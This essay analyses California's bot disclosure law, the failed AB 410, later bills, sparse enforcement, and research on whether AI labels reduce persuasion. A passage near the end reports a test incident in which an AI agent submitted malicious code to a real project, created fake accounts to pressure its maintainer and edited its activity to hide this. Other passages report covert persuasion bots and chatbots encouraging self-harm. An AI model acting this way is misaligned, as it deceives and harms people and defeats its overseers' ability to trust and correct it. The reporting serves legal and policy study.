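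These participants would have learned nothing new from a bot label. The hidden campaign was weak partly because the subject seldom came up, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. It also had little effect on the people it reached, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because they usually got only a brief mention. The experiment covered one issue that few people care much about, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still persuaded them, which is a reason not to expect too much from awareness.

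*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a speaker's apparent identity matters. Some of the 554 participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers described the chatbot as an AI, and by nearly 13 when they described it as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the remaining participants may have been more trusting.

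Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found no significant difference in a similar experiment with 955 people. They called the chatbot either an AI or an "expert", but only 45% of the expert group clearly described it as human, so this was a weaker test. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health topics and growing wariness of chatbots may also explain why the results differ.

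Neither team included a group that was told nothing about who was speaking, so their experiments concern bots that pretend to be people, not bots that don't say what they are. The chatbot was also arguing against false beliefs, which is a benefit that disclosure might reduce.

Older research looks less favourable to AI than these results do, partly because it often measured how people rated an argument or its source rather than whether the argument persuaded them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when the label named an AI. But people can rate an argument lower and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels lowered perceived accuracy and interest in a policy but had no significant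 effect on support for it.

Telling people about a chatbot's methods or motives seems to protect them from persuasion better than telling them that it is a chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that short AI-literacy warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% across its combined experiments, without significantly reducing general trust in AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are also harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

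A state therefore has little evidence to defend a bare bot label as protection against persuasion. It would have better evidence for requiring operators to disclose a bot's purpose. That requirement need not identify anyone, but it would compel operators to say much more, and it would depend on them describing the purpose honestly. A general warning about manipulation would not rely on operators' honesty, but it would be harder to defend as a plain statement of fact.

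### Sales and cooperation

Early experiments outside politics found much larger effects. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

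The same year, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other although both do better if they cooperate. Bots that passed for people got more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were bots. Players stayed biased against the bots even after seeing them cooperate.

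Both experiments predate today's chatbots, so their exact figures are a poor guide to the present. More recent work still finds a penalty for disclosure, though much of it concerns people who disclose that they used AI, rather than bots. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in individuals and organisations. *How to Disclose?* (2026) examines a crowdfunding platform that began to require such disclosure. Disclosure did less damage to creators who had used AI for only part of a project, and explicit disclosures made backers think better of a creator's competence.

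*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested how Reddit users react to an openly automated account. The researchers gave small awards to randomly selected users, some from an apparent human and some from an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The study covered 2,442 cases, including a control group. People were more likely to thank the apparent human. Users who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group, although the researchers did not correct this result for the number of comparisons they made.

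A labelled bot can still be useful. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the bot had this effect even when it disclosed that it was an AI.

These results could help either side in court. If customers act differently once they know they are talking to a bot, a state can plausibly argue that hiding this misleads them. But the results also cast doubt on Lamo and Calo's view that a label would hardly detract from a seller's message, at least for sales calls. Lost sales probably won't be enough to defeat a law under the lenient Zauderer test, but a political or artistic speaker who loses an audience has a stronger objection.

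### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts. For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, and a language model chose the best. Some replies were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. Others drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the poster's past posts.

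The accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found that about 43% of the comments claimed some identity and 65% appealed to personal experience.

The forum's users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. A delta shows that someone found an argument convincing at the time, but the new opinion may not have lasted. The researchers had no labelled accounts for comparison, because they thought disclosure would make the study unfeasible. Their experiment therefore can't show how many fewer deltas the accounts would have received with a label.

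The researchers told the forum's moderators that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators replied that nobody had asked them or the users, and that OpenAI had studied the same subject with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Another researcher asked whether a forum that depends on trust could still serve its purpose if its members suspected one another of being bots.

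The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that, according to a university spokesperson, the researchers themselves decided not to publish.

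A label might weaken persuasion that depends on an invented life. The messages in most of the labelling experiments relied on facts, which a reader can weigh without knowing who supplied them. "As a rape survivor, I think" is an argument only if a survivor is speaking, and an AI label would expose it as fiction. Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels could matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. *Labeling AI-generated media online* provides some indirect support. In its two experiments, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, perhaps because people treat a photograph as evidence.

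Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure alone cannot deal with the way such accounts make themselves seem credible. That seems right for accounts that cite outside sources, as three-quarters of the comments did, but too pessimistic for accounts that invent a personal history.

### False crowds

*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) warned that bots could create the impression of a grassroots movement. Later evidence is mostly observational. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) reports that bots' posts resemble one another more than people's posts do, and that bot activity correlates with public sentiment. The correlation doesn't show that the bots changed anyone's mind. No published experiment seems to have tested whether labeling bots makes a fake grassroots movement less convincing.

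Bot labels probably do little to expose faked public support. Suppose a developer runs a thousand accounts in favour of a new stadium and labels every one as a bot. The labels are true, but they don't reveal that one person runs all the accounts, so a reader can't rule out that a thousand residents each set up a bot. Many people will never see the labels, because they see only a count of likes or a topic's place on a trending list. A developer who wants to fake public support also has a reason to leave the labels off.

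Oda and colleagues point out that bots with little influence on any one person can make up for it through persistence, placement and numbers. A label that made each account slightly less persuasive would do little if the operator could cheaply create more accounts.

Labels could help anyone who counts comments or accounts. A government agency could set aside labelled comments on a proposed rule, and a platform could leave labelled accounts out of its trending lists. But most of the benefit would come from the rule excluding them from the count, and only if operators obeyed the disclosure law. The harm comes from one person controlling many apparent voices, whether or not they are automated. A hundred paid workers typing by hand could cause the same harm without triggering a bot law.

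### What people infer from a missing label

Labelling some bots may make people more likely to think the rest are human. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking: when a platform marks only some false stories as false, readers become more likely to believe the unmarked ones. This "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

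AI labels on images have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which the labels reduced belief in false claims paired with AI-generated pictures. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures. It is reasonable to expect the same of labels on accounts, though these experiments tested stories and images.

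How confident readers can be that an unlabelled account is a person depends on how many bots comply. Suppose 40 of every 100 accounts are bots, and half of them adopt labels. Of the 80 accounts without a label, 20 are bots, so the chance that an unlabelled account is a bot has fallen from 40% to 25%. Readers who understand this are better informed than before, but those who assume that everyone obeys the law will take all 20 for people. Those 20 probably include most of the scammers and fake residents, since the operators of weather bots had no reason to hide them.

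## What California's bot disclosure law says

California's 2018 bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, prohibits a particular kind of deception by bot, and operators who disclose that they are using a bot are not liable. The law doesn't require a label on every bot, so someone who runs a weather bot doesn't have to label it. Senator Robert Hertzberg wrote the bill, which took effect on 1 July 2019 as four short sections of the Business and Professions Code, 17940 to 17943.

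The prohibition is a single long sentence, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* reproduces in full. A person violates it by:

1. using a bot
2. to communicate or interact online with another person in California
3. with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
4. "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication"
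5. in order to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.

A prosecutor has to prove all five. Even then, an operator who disclosed that the bot was a bot is not liable.

### Accounts, people and places

Section 17940 defines a bot as an automated online account if "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person. The word "account" fits a bot on a social network better than the chat window on a shop's website, which has no profile to look up or follow. A court might read the word broadly enough to include chat windows. But AB 410, the 2025 bill that would have broadened the law, added "or application" to the definition, which would have been unnecessary if the old wording plainly included them.

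The definition also has a drafting flaw. The same section defines "person" to include corporations, associations and government agencies. A company could argue that its bot is not legally a bot because its posts are the result of a person, the company itself. Courts are unlikely to accept this argument, because it would leave the law almost nothing to prohibit. The March 2025 version of AB 410 would have ruled it out by changing "person" to "human being".

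The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. The message itself apparently doesn't have to be public, so a private message on a social network probably counts. A message on a company's internal chat system does not, because the system isn't public-facing. The law also doesn't cover Google's Duplex, which telephones restaurants. Whether it covers email is less clear.

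The law applies only when the audience is in California, but the operator can be anywhere. A firm in Ohio whose bots sell to Californians has to comply. The text leaves open whether the firm must know where its customers are.

### The ten-million-visitor threshold

Some descriptions of the law say it applies only on very large sites. For example, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University praises the law for targeting platforms with at least ten million monthly visitors in the United States.

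California's bot disclosure law covers bots on public-facing websites and apps of any size. The threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors appears only in the definition of "online platform". The law uses that term just once elsewhere, in section 17942, which says the law imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms". The prohibition uses the word "online" instead, which the law defines without a minimum audience. A bot that posts fake reviews on a neighbourhood forum with 500 members can therefore violate the law.

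AB 410 would have repealed the clause protecting platforms. Its final text also deleted the definition of "online platform", which would have had no function without that clause.

An easy mistake about the definition of a bot may have contributed to the confusion. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised existing law and described a bot as "an automated online account on an online platform" that is designed to behave like a person's account. That wording may come from an early draft, but the statute does not use it. If it did, the threshold would limit the prohibition.

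The protective clause covers only large platforms, but a small forum has no duties as a host either, because the prohibition applies only to someone who uses a bot. The clause is more likely to matter to a large platform that runs its own bots, as Meta did with Liv. Meta could argue that the law imposes no duty on it at all. A prosecutor would answer that the clause protects Meta as a host of other people's accounts, not as the user of a bot.

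### The duties that platforms escaped

Early versions of SB 1001 would have required platforms to accept user reports of suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each account. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the model for this process was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law under which platforms take down material after a copyright complaint.

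The essay argues that such a system would have silenced people. A platform loses little by wrongly removing an account but risks a penalty by ignoring a valid report, so it will usually remove the account. Anyone who dislikes an account can exploit this by reporting it. Political candidates, small businesses and the president of Ecuador have used copyright complaints in a similar way.

Platforms would also have made honest mistakes. They can check internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes, but these signals also make people look suspicious if they hide their location for privacy or dictate their posts because of a disability. Users who file reports can't see these signals. An account holder who wanted to contest a bot label would probably have had to prove who they were.

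Another of the essay's objections was that a law defining bots by automation alone would cover holiday auto-replies and scheduled posts. The words "all or substantially all" were meant to exclude such tools, and they probably do, but the owner of an account that publishes only scheduled posts would have to argue that a person wrote them.

The legislature dropped the reporting system before passing the bill. The objections to it were strong, since a 72-hour deadline would have given platforms little time to investigate and the person accused little time to respond. But without it, only prosecutors have any duty under the law to look for undisclosed bots.

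The essay regards the narrower law as a possible model for other states.

### What the operator must intend

An operator who gives a bot a human name and photograph, hoping that readers will take it for a person, has the necessary intent to mislead them about its identity, even if the bot never lies about itself. That intent is missing if the operator never thought about the matter, however many people mistake the bot for a person. The National AI Youth Council, which sponsored AB 410, called this intent-based standard outdated.

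The hardest part of the law to interpret is the wording on deceiving someone about "the content of the communication." The Knight essay notes that the law is unclear about whether it has one intent requirement or two.

Suppose a developer wants voters to approve a new stadium and runs bots that pose as residents. One posts that the stadium will create 900 jobs, although the developer's own estimate is 200. That post deceives readers about both identity and content. Another bot posts, accurately, that the stadium will seat 30,000 people. This post is lawful if a violation requires both kinds of deception, but unlawful if one is enough, because readers think they are getting a neighbour's view when they are getting the developer's.

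The wording favours reading the law as having two requirements, one about identity and one about content, because courts usually try to give each phrase in a statute some effect. The word "knowingly" also suggests that the operator must know that something in the message is false.

A court would probably require deception about both identity and content, partly because this narrower reading raises fewer First Amendment problems. The best argument for requiring only deception about identity comes from the disclosure defence. A bot label corrects a false impression about identity but not a false estimate of jobs, so it would be odd for a label to excuse an operator if false content were essential to the violation. The Assembly committee also briefly described the 2018 law as a ban on bots "posing as humans" to induce sales or influence elections, without mentioning deception about content.

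In practice, the two readings will often give the same result, because a bot that pretends to be a person tends to invent personal details. A bot that posts "I have lived here for thirty years and I'm voting yes" is giving false content as well as a false identity.

The law applies only if the operator is also seeking a sale or a vote, so it excludes some cruel uses of bots. A romance scammer whose bot asks a man for a gift isn't selling him anything, so a prosecutor would have to rely on ordinary fraud law. Bots that collect donations, email addresses or followers may fall outside the law for the same reason.

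The part about votes also has no time limit and covers ballot measures as well as candidates. But the vote has to take place "in an election", so the law does not cover a bot that tries to influence a city council's vote on a new car park.

### Disclosure as a defence

To qualify for the defence, a disclosure must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot interacts with. The law does not specify the disclosure's wording, location or frequency. A line in the account's profile may not be enough, since someone who sees the account's posts in a feed may never open the profile.

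The law also does not expressly require a bot's statements to match its label. Meta's character Max denied being an AI despite the notice in the app. A company whose sales bot did the same could cite the notice as its disclosure. A prosecutor could reply that a notice is not clear if the bot contradicts it. That seems the better argument, but the statute does not settle the question.

Disclosure is only a defence, so an operator who deceives nobody doesn't need it. Section 17941 does refer to "the disclosure required by this section", which suggests that every operator must disclose, but the sentence before it only protects operators who disclose from liability. The phrase is too weak a basis for a general duty to label bots.

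Section 17942 leaves every other legal duty in place, so a seller who labels its bot can still violate California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition.

### Five cases

Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot called Emma on its website. Emma gives accurate delivery times and never mentions being a bot, and some customers think she works in the office. Most people probably imagine a case like this when they hear about a bot disclosure law, but the shop probably hasn't violated California's 2018 law. Even if the owner chose the name to make customers think Emma was human, the owner did not want to deceive them about the content of her answers. If the law is read to require only deception about identity, the result would depend on why the owner chose a human name. The chat window also may not be an "account" under the law.

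**Fake customers.** A mattress company runs forty automated accounts that pose as satisfied buyers. One of them writes, "I've slept on mine for a year and my back pain is gone." The company knows the buyer doesn't exist and wants readers to buy mattresses, so it has violated the law on any reading. Labelling the accounts as bots would give the company a defence under section 17941, but it would also show readers that the reviews are fake.

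A landlords' group might use bots posing as tenants to spread invented stories about rent control without naming any candidate. If a rent-control measure is on the November ballot, the group is trying to influence a vote in an election. If there is no measure but the candidates for mayor disagree about rent control, a prosecutor has to prove that the group meant to influence the election and not just public opinion. That would be harder to prove if the group ran the same stories every year.

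If the group wants to persuade officials instead of voters, the law does not apply. In 2025, for example, the air-quality authority for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. Many came from a platform that uses AI to generate messages. The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had never written, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The authority's board rejected the plan, but the law did not apply because the board's vote was not an election.

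If software publishes seventy posts a week on a campaign volunteer's account and she writes another thirty, the automated share is probably too small to count as "substantially all", so the account would probably not be a bot. If she wrote only two posts in a hundred, it probably would be a bot. The exact threshold is unclear, but an operator who is worried about it can write a few more posts by hand.

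The volunteer's account gets harder to classify if the software also likes 5,000 posts a week. Because the definition refers to "actions or posts", a prosecutor could count each like as an action and conclude that software does nearly everything on the account. The volunteer would answer that people read her posts and hardly notice her likes.

If she instead approves every generated post before it appears, she has a good argument that the posts are the result of a person, since nothing gets published without her decision. The argument is weaker if she approves a hundred posts with one click.

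In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, set several models a hacking exercise in which an AI agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI found no resulting harm.

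Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It had a difficult goal, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could not reach the goal within the limits of the exercise. Such behaviour was uncommon even in these permissive conditions: the institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total.

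California's law would not have covered these accounts wherever the maintainer lived, because the maintainer was not a customer or a voter. But an agent could do something similar for a business. Suppose the bakery owner again tells an agent only to bring in more customers, and this time the agent posts rave reviews of the sourdough from five made-up regulars. The reviews deceive people in order to sell bread, but the law requires a person to have intended that, and software is not a person under section 17940. The baker did not intend it, so no one has violated the law.

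She faces greater legal risk if she finds the accounts and leaves them running. She is then knowingly using deceptive bots, and a prosecutor could infer that she wants the deception to continue. The law creates a poor incentive, because an owner who never checks what the agent writes is safer than one who does.

Legislators could not easily solve the problem by making the law depend on what the agent intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident for the UK institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model had often stated, on poor evidence, that the people it targeted were simulated. Yet in later simulations it frequently continued its attack in situations where it said, if the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A court would therefore find evidence both for and against the claim that the model meant to mislead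 a real person. Under a rule that makes the owner responsible for the result, the court would not have to decide what the model intended.

### AB 410's broader duty

AB 410 contained a rule of that kind. Assemblymember Lori Wilson's earliest text, from February 2025, would have made it unlawful to use any undisclosed bot to communicate with a person in California online, whatever the purpose. In March she restored the 2018 prohibition and added separate duties alongside it. Under the final text, dated 3 April, anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it:

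- disclosed, when it first communicated with someone, that it was a bot and not a human being
- answered truthfully if the person later asked
- did not try to mislead anyone about being a bot.

None of these duties depended on the operator's intent. The baker would have been liable for the regular customers her agent invented even if she hadn't known about them. The furniture shop would have had to label Emma if it ran on generative AI and a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The landlords' group would have had to label autonomous bots of that kind whether or not an election was near.

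The duty to disclose when a bot "first communicates" with someone works well for conversations. It is less clear how it would apply to public posts, which different people first read at different times. An operator would have had to label every post unless a court accepted a label on the profile.

Wilson also agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight. The Assembly committee compared this exemption to a 2024 California law on AI-written messages to patients, which requires no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read or reviewed the message. The nurse who uses a language model to disguise her writing style would have benefited, because she approves every post before publishing it.

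But the bill expressed this exemption only through the word "autonomously", which it did not define. A company might employ one person to watch a thousand conversations and step in when a customer gets angry. That is a form of oversight, but the other 999 customers would still be talking to an unlabelled bot. The exemption would have been clearer if it had required a human to approve each message before the bot sent it.

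Another of the bill's definitions would have created an unexpected gap. The final version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed, limited the whole law, including the 2018 prohibition, to generative AI. A mattress company that used a simple script to post forty prewritten fake reviews would violate the 2018 law but would not have violated the amended one. Legislators could have avoided this by keeping the old definition for the old prohibition.

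The 2018 law does not specify a penalty or an enforcer. AB 410 would have let the attorney general and local government lawyers, such as district and city attorneys, seek court orders and $1,000 per violation. The bill did not define a violation. If every undisclosed conversation counted as one, a bot that spoke to 10,000 people could cost its operator $10 million. If each bot counted once, the same operator would owe $1,000, a trivial amount for a large company.

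### Oakland Privacy's objection and the bill's end

Besides objecting to the suggestion that a bot might be a legal person, Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee that people use aliases online to express opinions that could get them fired or harassed, and that most whistleblowing on the internet depends on anonymity. The group expected people to eventually use bots for whistleblowing. One of its members had already built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever certain Bay Area local governments had surveillance technology on their agendas. That bot was openly automated, so a label would not have harmed it, but it illustrates the group's point that bots can serve the public.

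The group preferred the 2018 law's focus on deception for money or votes, and would accept extending it to other deceptive uses. Wilson's amendments addressed legal personhood and exempted the most likely whistleblowers, who check their posts before publishing. The amendments did not limit the bill to deceptive bots.

Few legislators shared the objection. According to LegiScan, the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 on 3 June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 in July. It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. That committee warned in its analysis of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts, where a day's work costs about $10,500 in staff time. The California Department of Justice expected no significant cost from this bill alone.

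On 29 August 2025 the committee held AB 410 "under submission", meaning it kept the bill instead of sending it to the full Senate. The official record gives no reason. The bill made no further progress and died when the two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026.

### Narrower bills in 2026

The 2018 prohibition was still in force in June 2026, when the Assembly committee cited it in its analysis of another bill. That year, legislators separately addressed two of the situations the prohibition doesn't cover.

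On 28 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, which requires companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot. When a customer asks for a human, large businesses must also try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). The law covers work like Emma's, whether or not the shop meant to deceive anyone. It doesn't affect bots that post about politics or art.

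SB 1159 responded to the large number of comments about gas appliances. Under amendments its author accepted in June 2026, a person may not knowingly use AI to pretend that a human has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. These limits fit the harm better than a bot label does, because the apparent number of objectors misled the air-quality board. Both houses passed the bill without a dissenting vote and sent it to the governor on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

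Oakland Privacy opposed this bill too. California's open-meetings law lets people comment to local bodies under an alias, and the group feared that officials could not reliably tell human comments from automated ones without prying into who the commenters were. The First Amendment Coalition, another opponent, worried that an agency could ignore a real person by declaring them an AI.

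## The enforcement record

California's bot disclosure law has been in force since 1 July 2019, but there is little sign that anyone has enforced it. General web searches in early December 2026 found no case by a public prosecutor and only one private lawsuit, in which a federal judge dismissed the claim based on the law. The searches did not cover press releases from the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys, or the databases that lawyers use to find court opinions, so they could easily have missed a local case that settled quietly.

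The legislature's papers also suggest that cases have been rare. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the California Senate Judiciary Committee both analysed AB 410, the bill to broaden the law. Neither mentioned a past enforcement action, though one would have helped to show whether the law worked or needed strengthening.

### The claim against Noom

In 2020, customers of Noom, a subscription weight-loss app, brought a class action against the company in a federal court in New York, mainly over trial periods that turned into paid memberships. According to Truth in Advertising's *Noom weight loss app*, they also complained that Noom had promised personalised plans from human "coaches" but sent members messages from bots.

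These facts are unusually good for a bot disclosure claim, because the customers said they had paid for a person's attention. Noom asked the judge to dismiss the whole complaint, which by then ran to 279 counts. Noom's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2021) argues against the bot claim in about a page. The only decision it lists for that page is Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), in which California's Supreme Court considered who has lost enough to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Noom therefore probably argued, at least in part, that the bots had not cost the customers any money.

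On 5 August 2021 Judge Lorna Schofield dismissed the part of the customers' unfair competition claim that rested on the bot law. Lee (2021), who covered the hearing, reported that the judge left 274 counts standing. The *Nichols v Noom Settlement agreement* (2022) records the dismissal but not her reasons. She may have found no lost money, no intent to deceive, or too little detail in the complaint. The ruling therefore does little to clarify what the bot law means.

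Noom agreed in principle to settle less than six weeks later. *Diet App Noom Agrees to Pay $56 Million To Settle Class Suit* reports that the company paid $56 million in cash and offered $6 million in subscription credits. The beneficiaries included customers whose subscriptions had renewed automatically. The court gave final approval in July 2022.

Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies that use bots, describes the bot claim and then the $56 million settlement, but doesn't mention that the claim was dismissed before the two sides settled. A reader could think that the bot law helped win the money.

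### Who can sue, and for how much

The bot law sets no penalty and names no enforcer, so a public prosecutor has to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A business practice that breaks another law counts as "unlawful" under that statute, so a company that violates the bot law violates both. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop the practice. District attorneys and some city and county lawyers have similar powers.

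The 2024 guide wrongly says that the bot law "expressly provides" for enforcement by the attorney general. In an earlier article, Perkins Coie had correctly traced that power to the Unfair Competition Law.

The maximum penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which California courts decide case by case. Suppose the mattress company's forty fake customers each post 25 reviews. The maximum is $100,000 if a court counts each account as a violation, and $2.5 million if it counts each review.

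Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) noted when the bot law was still a bill. Someone who read the fake reviews could sue only if they bought a mattress because of them. Plaintiffs who win can get their money back but cannot collect damages or the $2,500 penalties.

A private person probably can't sue directly under the bot law either. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (ABTL, 2019), an article for business trial lawyers, Richard Schwartz compares the law with a provision of California's Labor Code that also prohibited something without saying how to enforce the prohibition. The state's Supreme Court held in Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino (2010) that individuals could not sue under that provision. The court looked for signs that legislators had meant to allow private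 suits, and treated the legislative analysts' failure to mention such suits as strong evidence against that intent. Schwartz found no mention of them in the bot law's legislative history either.

The law's election provision is even harder to enforce. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices, and a campaign volunteer who runs a bot may not be doing business at all. A prosecutor would have a better case against a consultant who charges for the service. Voters can't easily sue, since they have usually lost no money, and Schwartz doubts they could prove the reliance and damages that an ordinary fraud claim requires.

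AB 410 would have closed this gap by letting government lawyers seek penalties from anyone who broke the bot law, whether or not they were in business.

### Why there are so few cases

For bots that sell things, the most convincing explanation is that other laws are easier to use. Schwartz points out that a plaintiff who can prove the two kinds of intent the bot law probably requires would only need to add that the victim justifiably relied on the lie to prove fraud. California's false advertising law requires less, because it applies even to a seller who merely should have known a claim was misleading. The Noom case fits this explanation, since the customers lost the bot claim but still had many others to settle.

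Another class action described by Above the Law shows how little a bot law may add. A man sued the owners of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, saying he had paid for credits to answer messages from "fembots" with fake profiles of women. If that is true, charging him to talk to women who didn't exist was deceptive whether or not a statute mentions bots.

The effect of the intent requirements on their own is harder to judge. They look demanding, but the searches found no prosecutor who had dropped a bot case because of them, though prosecutors seldom announce the cases they drop. Intent to mislead is also not hard to infer when a company has given its bot a false life story. The requirements probably matter mainly because the alternatives are less strict.

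Limited money and mistaken legal advice may partly explain the enforcement record. In 2018 the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the state Department of Justice to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigating and prosecuting violations. Schwartz took that to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. In his own article, he also mistakenly described the law as applying only to very large platforms, and a lawyer who relied on it would have turned some clients away.

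For election bots, a better explanation is that the operators are out of reach. The legislature's main example was Russia's 2016 campaign, in which agents published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million people on Facebook. A California district attorney has little chance of collecting a fine from a foreign intelligence service. This explanation is weaker for sales bots, because some sellers, such as Noom, operate openly, and every seller has to give customers a way to pay, which investigators can often trace.

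#### Could the silence mean that people obey?

Honest companies can comply by adding one sentence, and many do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it is the industry standard for language models and customer service bots to disclose that they are artificial, and gave Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama as examples. This could well be why nobody has sued over an ordinary shop's chatbot, though the law hardly covers such chatbots anyway.

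It can't explain the lack of cases against fake customers and fake voters, because a label would defeat their operators' purpose. Hidden automation is common. The same committee reported that Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024 because it had determined that they were bots. Most of those accounts were probably not trying to sell something to Californians or influence their votes, but it would be surprising if none were.

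Meta's figure also suggests that platforms do much of the enforcement that prosecutors don't. A platform can delete an account under its own rules without proving anyone's intent. But the operator faces no penalty and can open another account.

Platforms and their users also miss many bots. The committee cited a study in which researchers used models like ChatGPT to create accounts that the major platforms neither detected nor removed. In another study by the same researchers, most of about 1,000 participants could not tell posts by bots from posts by people. People who never learn they were dealing with a bot have nothing to report, so violations can be common without producing complaints.

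The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of compliance. A survey of how many bots used for sales or campaigning are labeled as bots would be much better.

### The states against Character.AI

State attorneys general have been much more willing to act against a chatbot company under their general consumer laws. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders in January 2026. The complaint alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while its chatbots exposed them to sexual content and material about self-harm, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, the usual maximum under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act. In October it added allegations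 that chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026).

These allegations don't depend on anyone mistaking a chatbot for a person. Kentucky comes closest to a complaint about disclosure when it alleges that some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. A bot label would not have fixed that, since a teenager can know that a character is software and still believe it has medical expertise.

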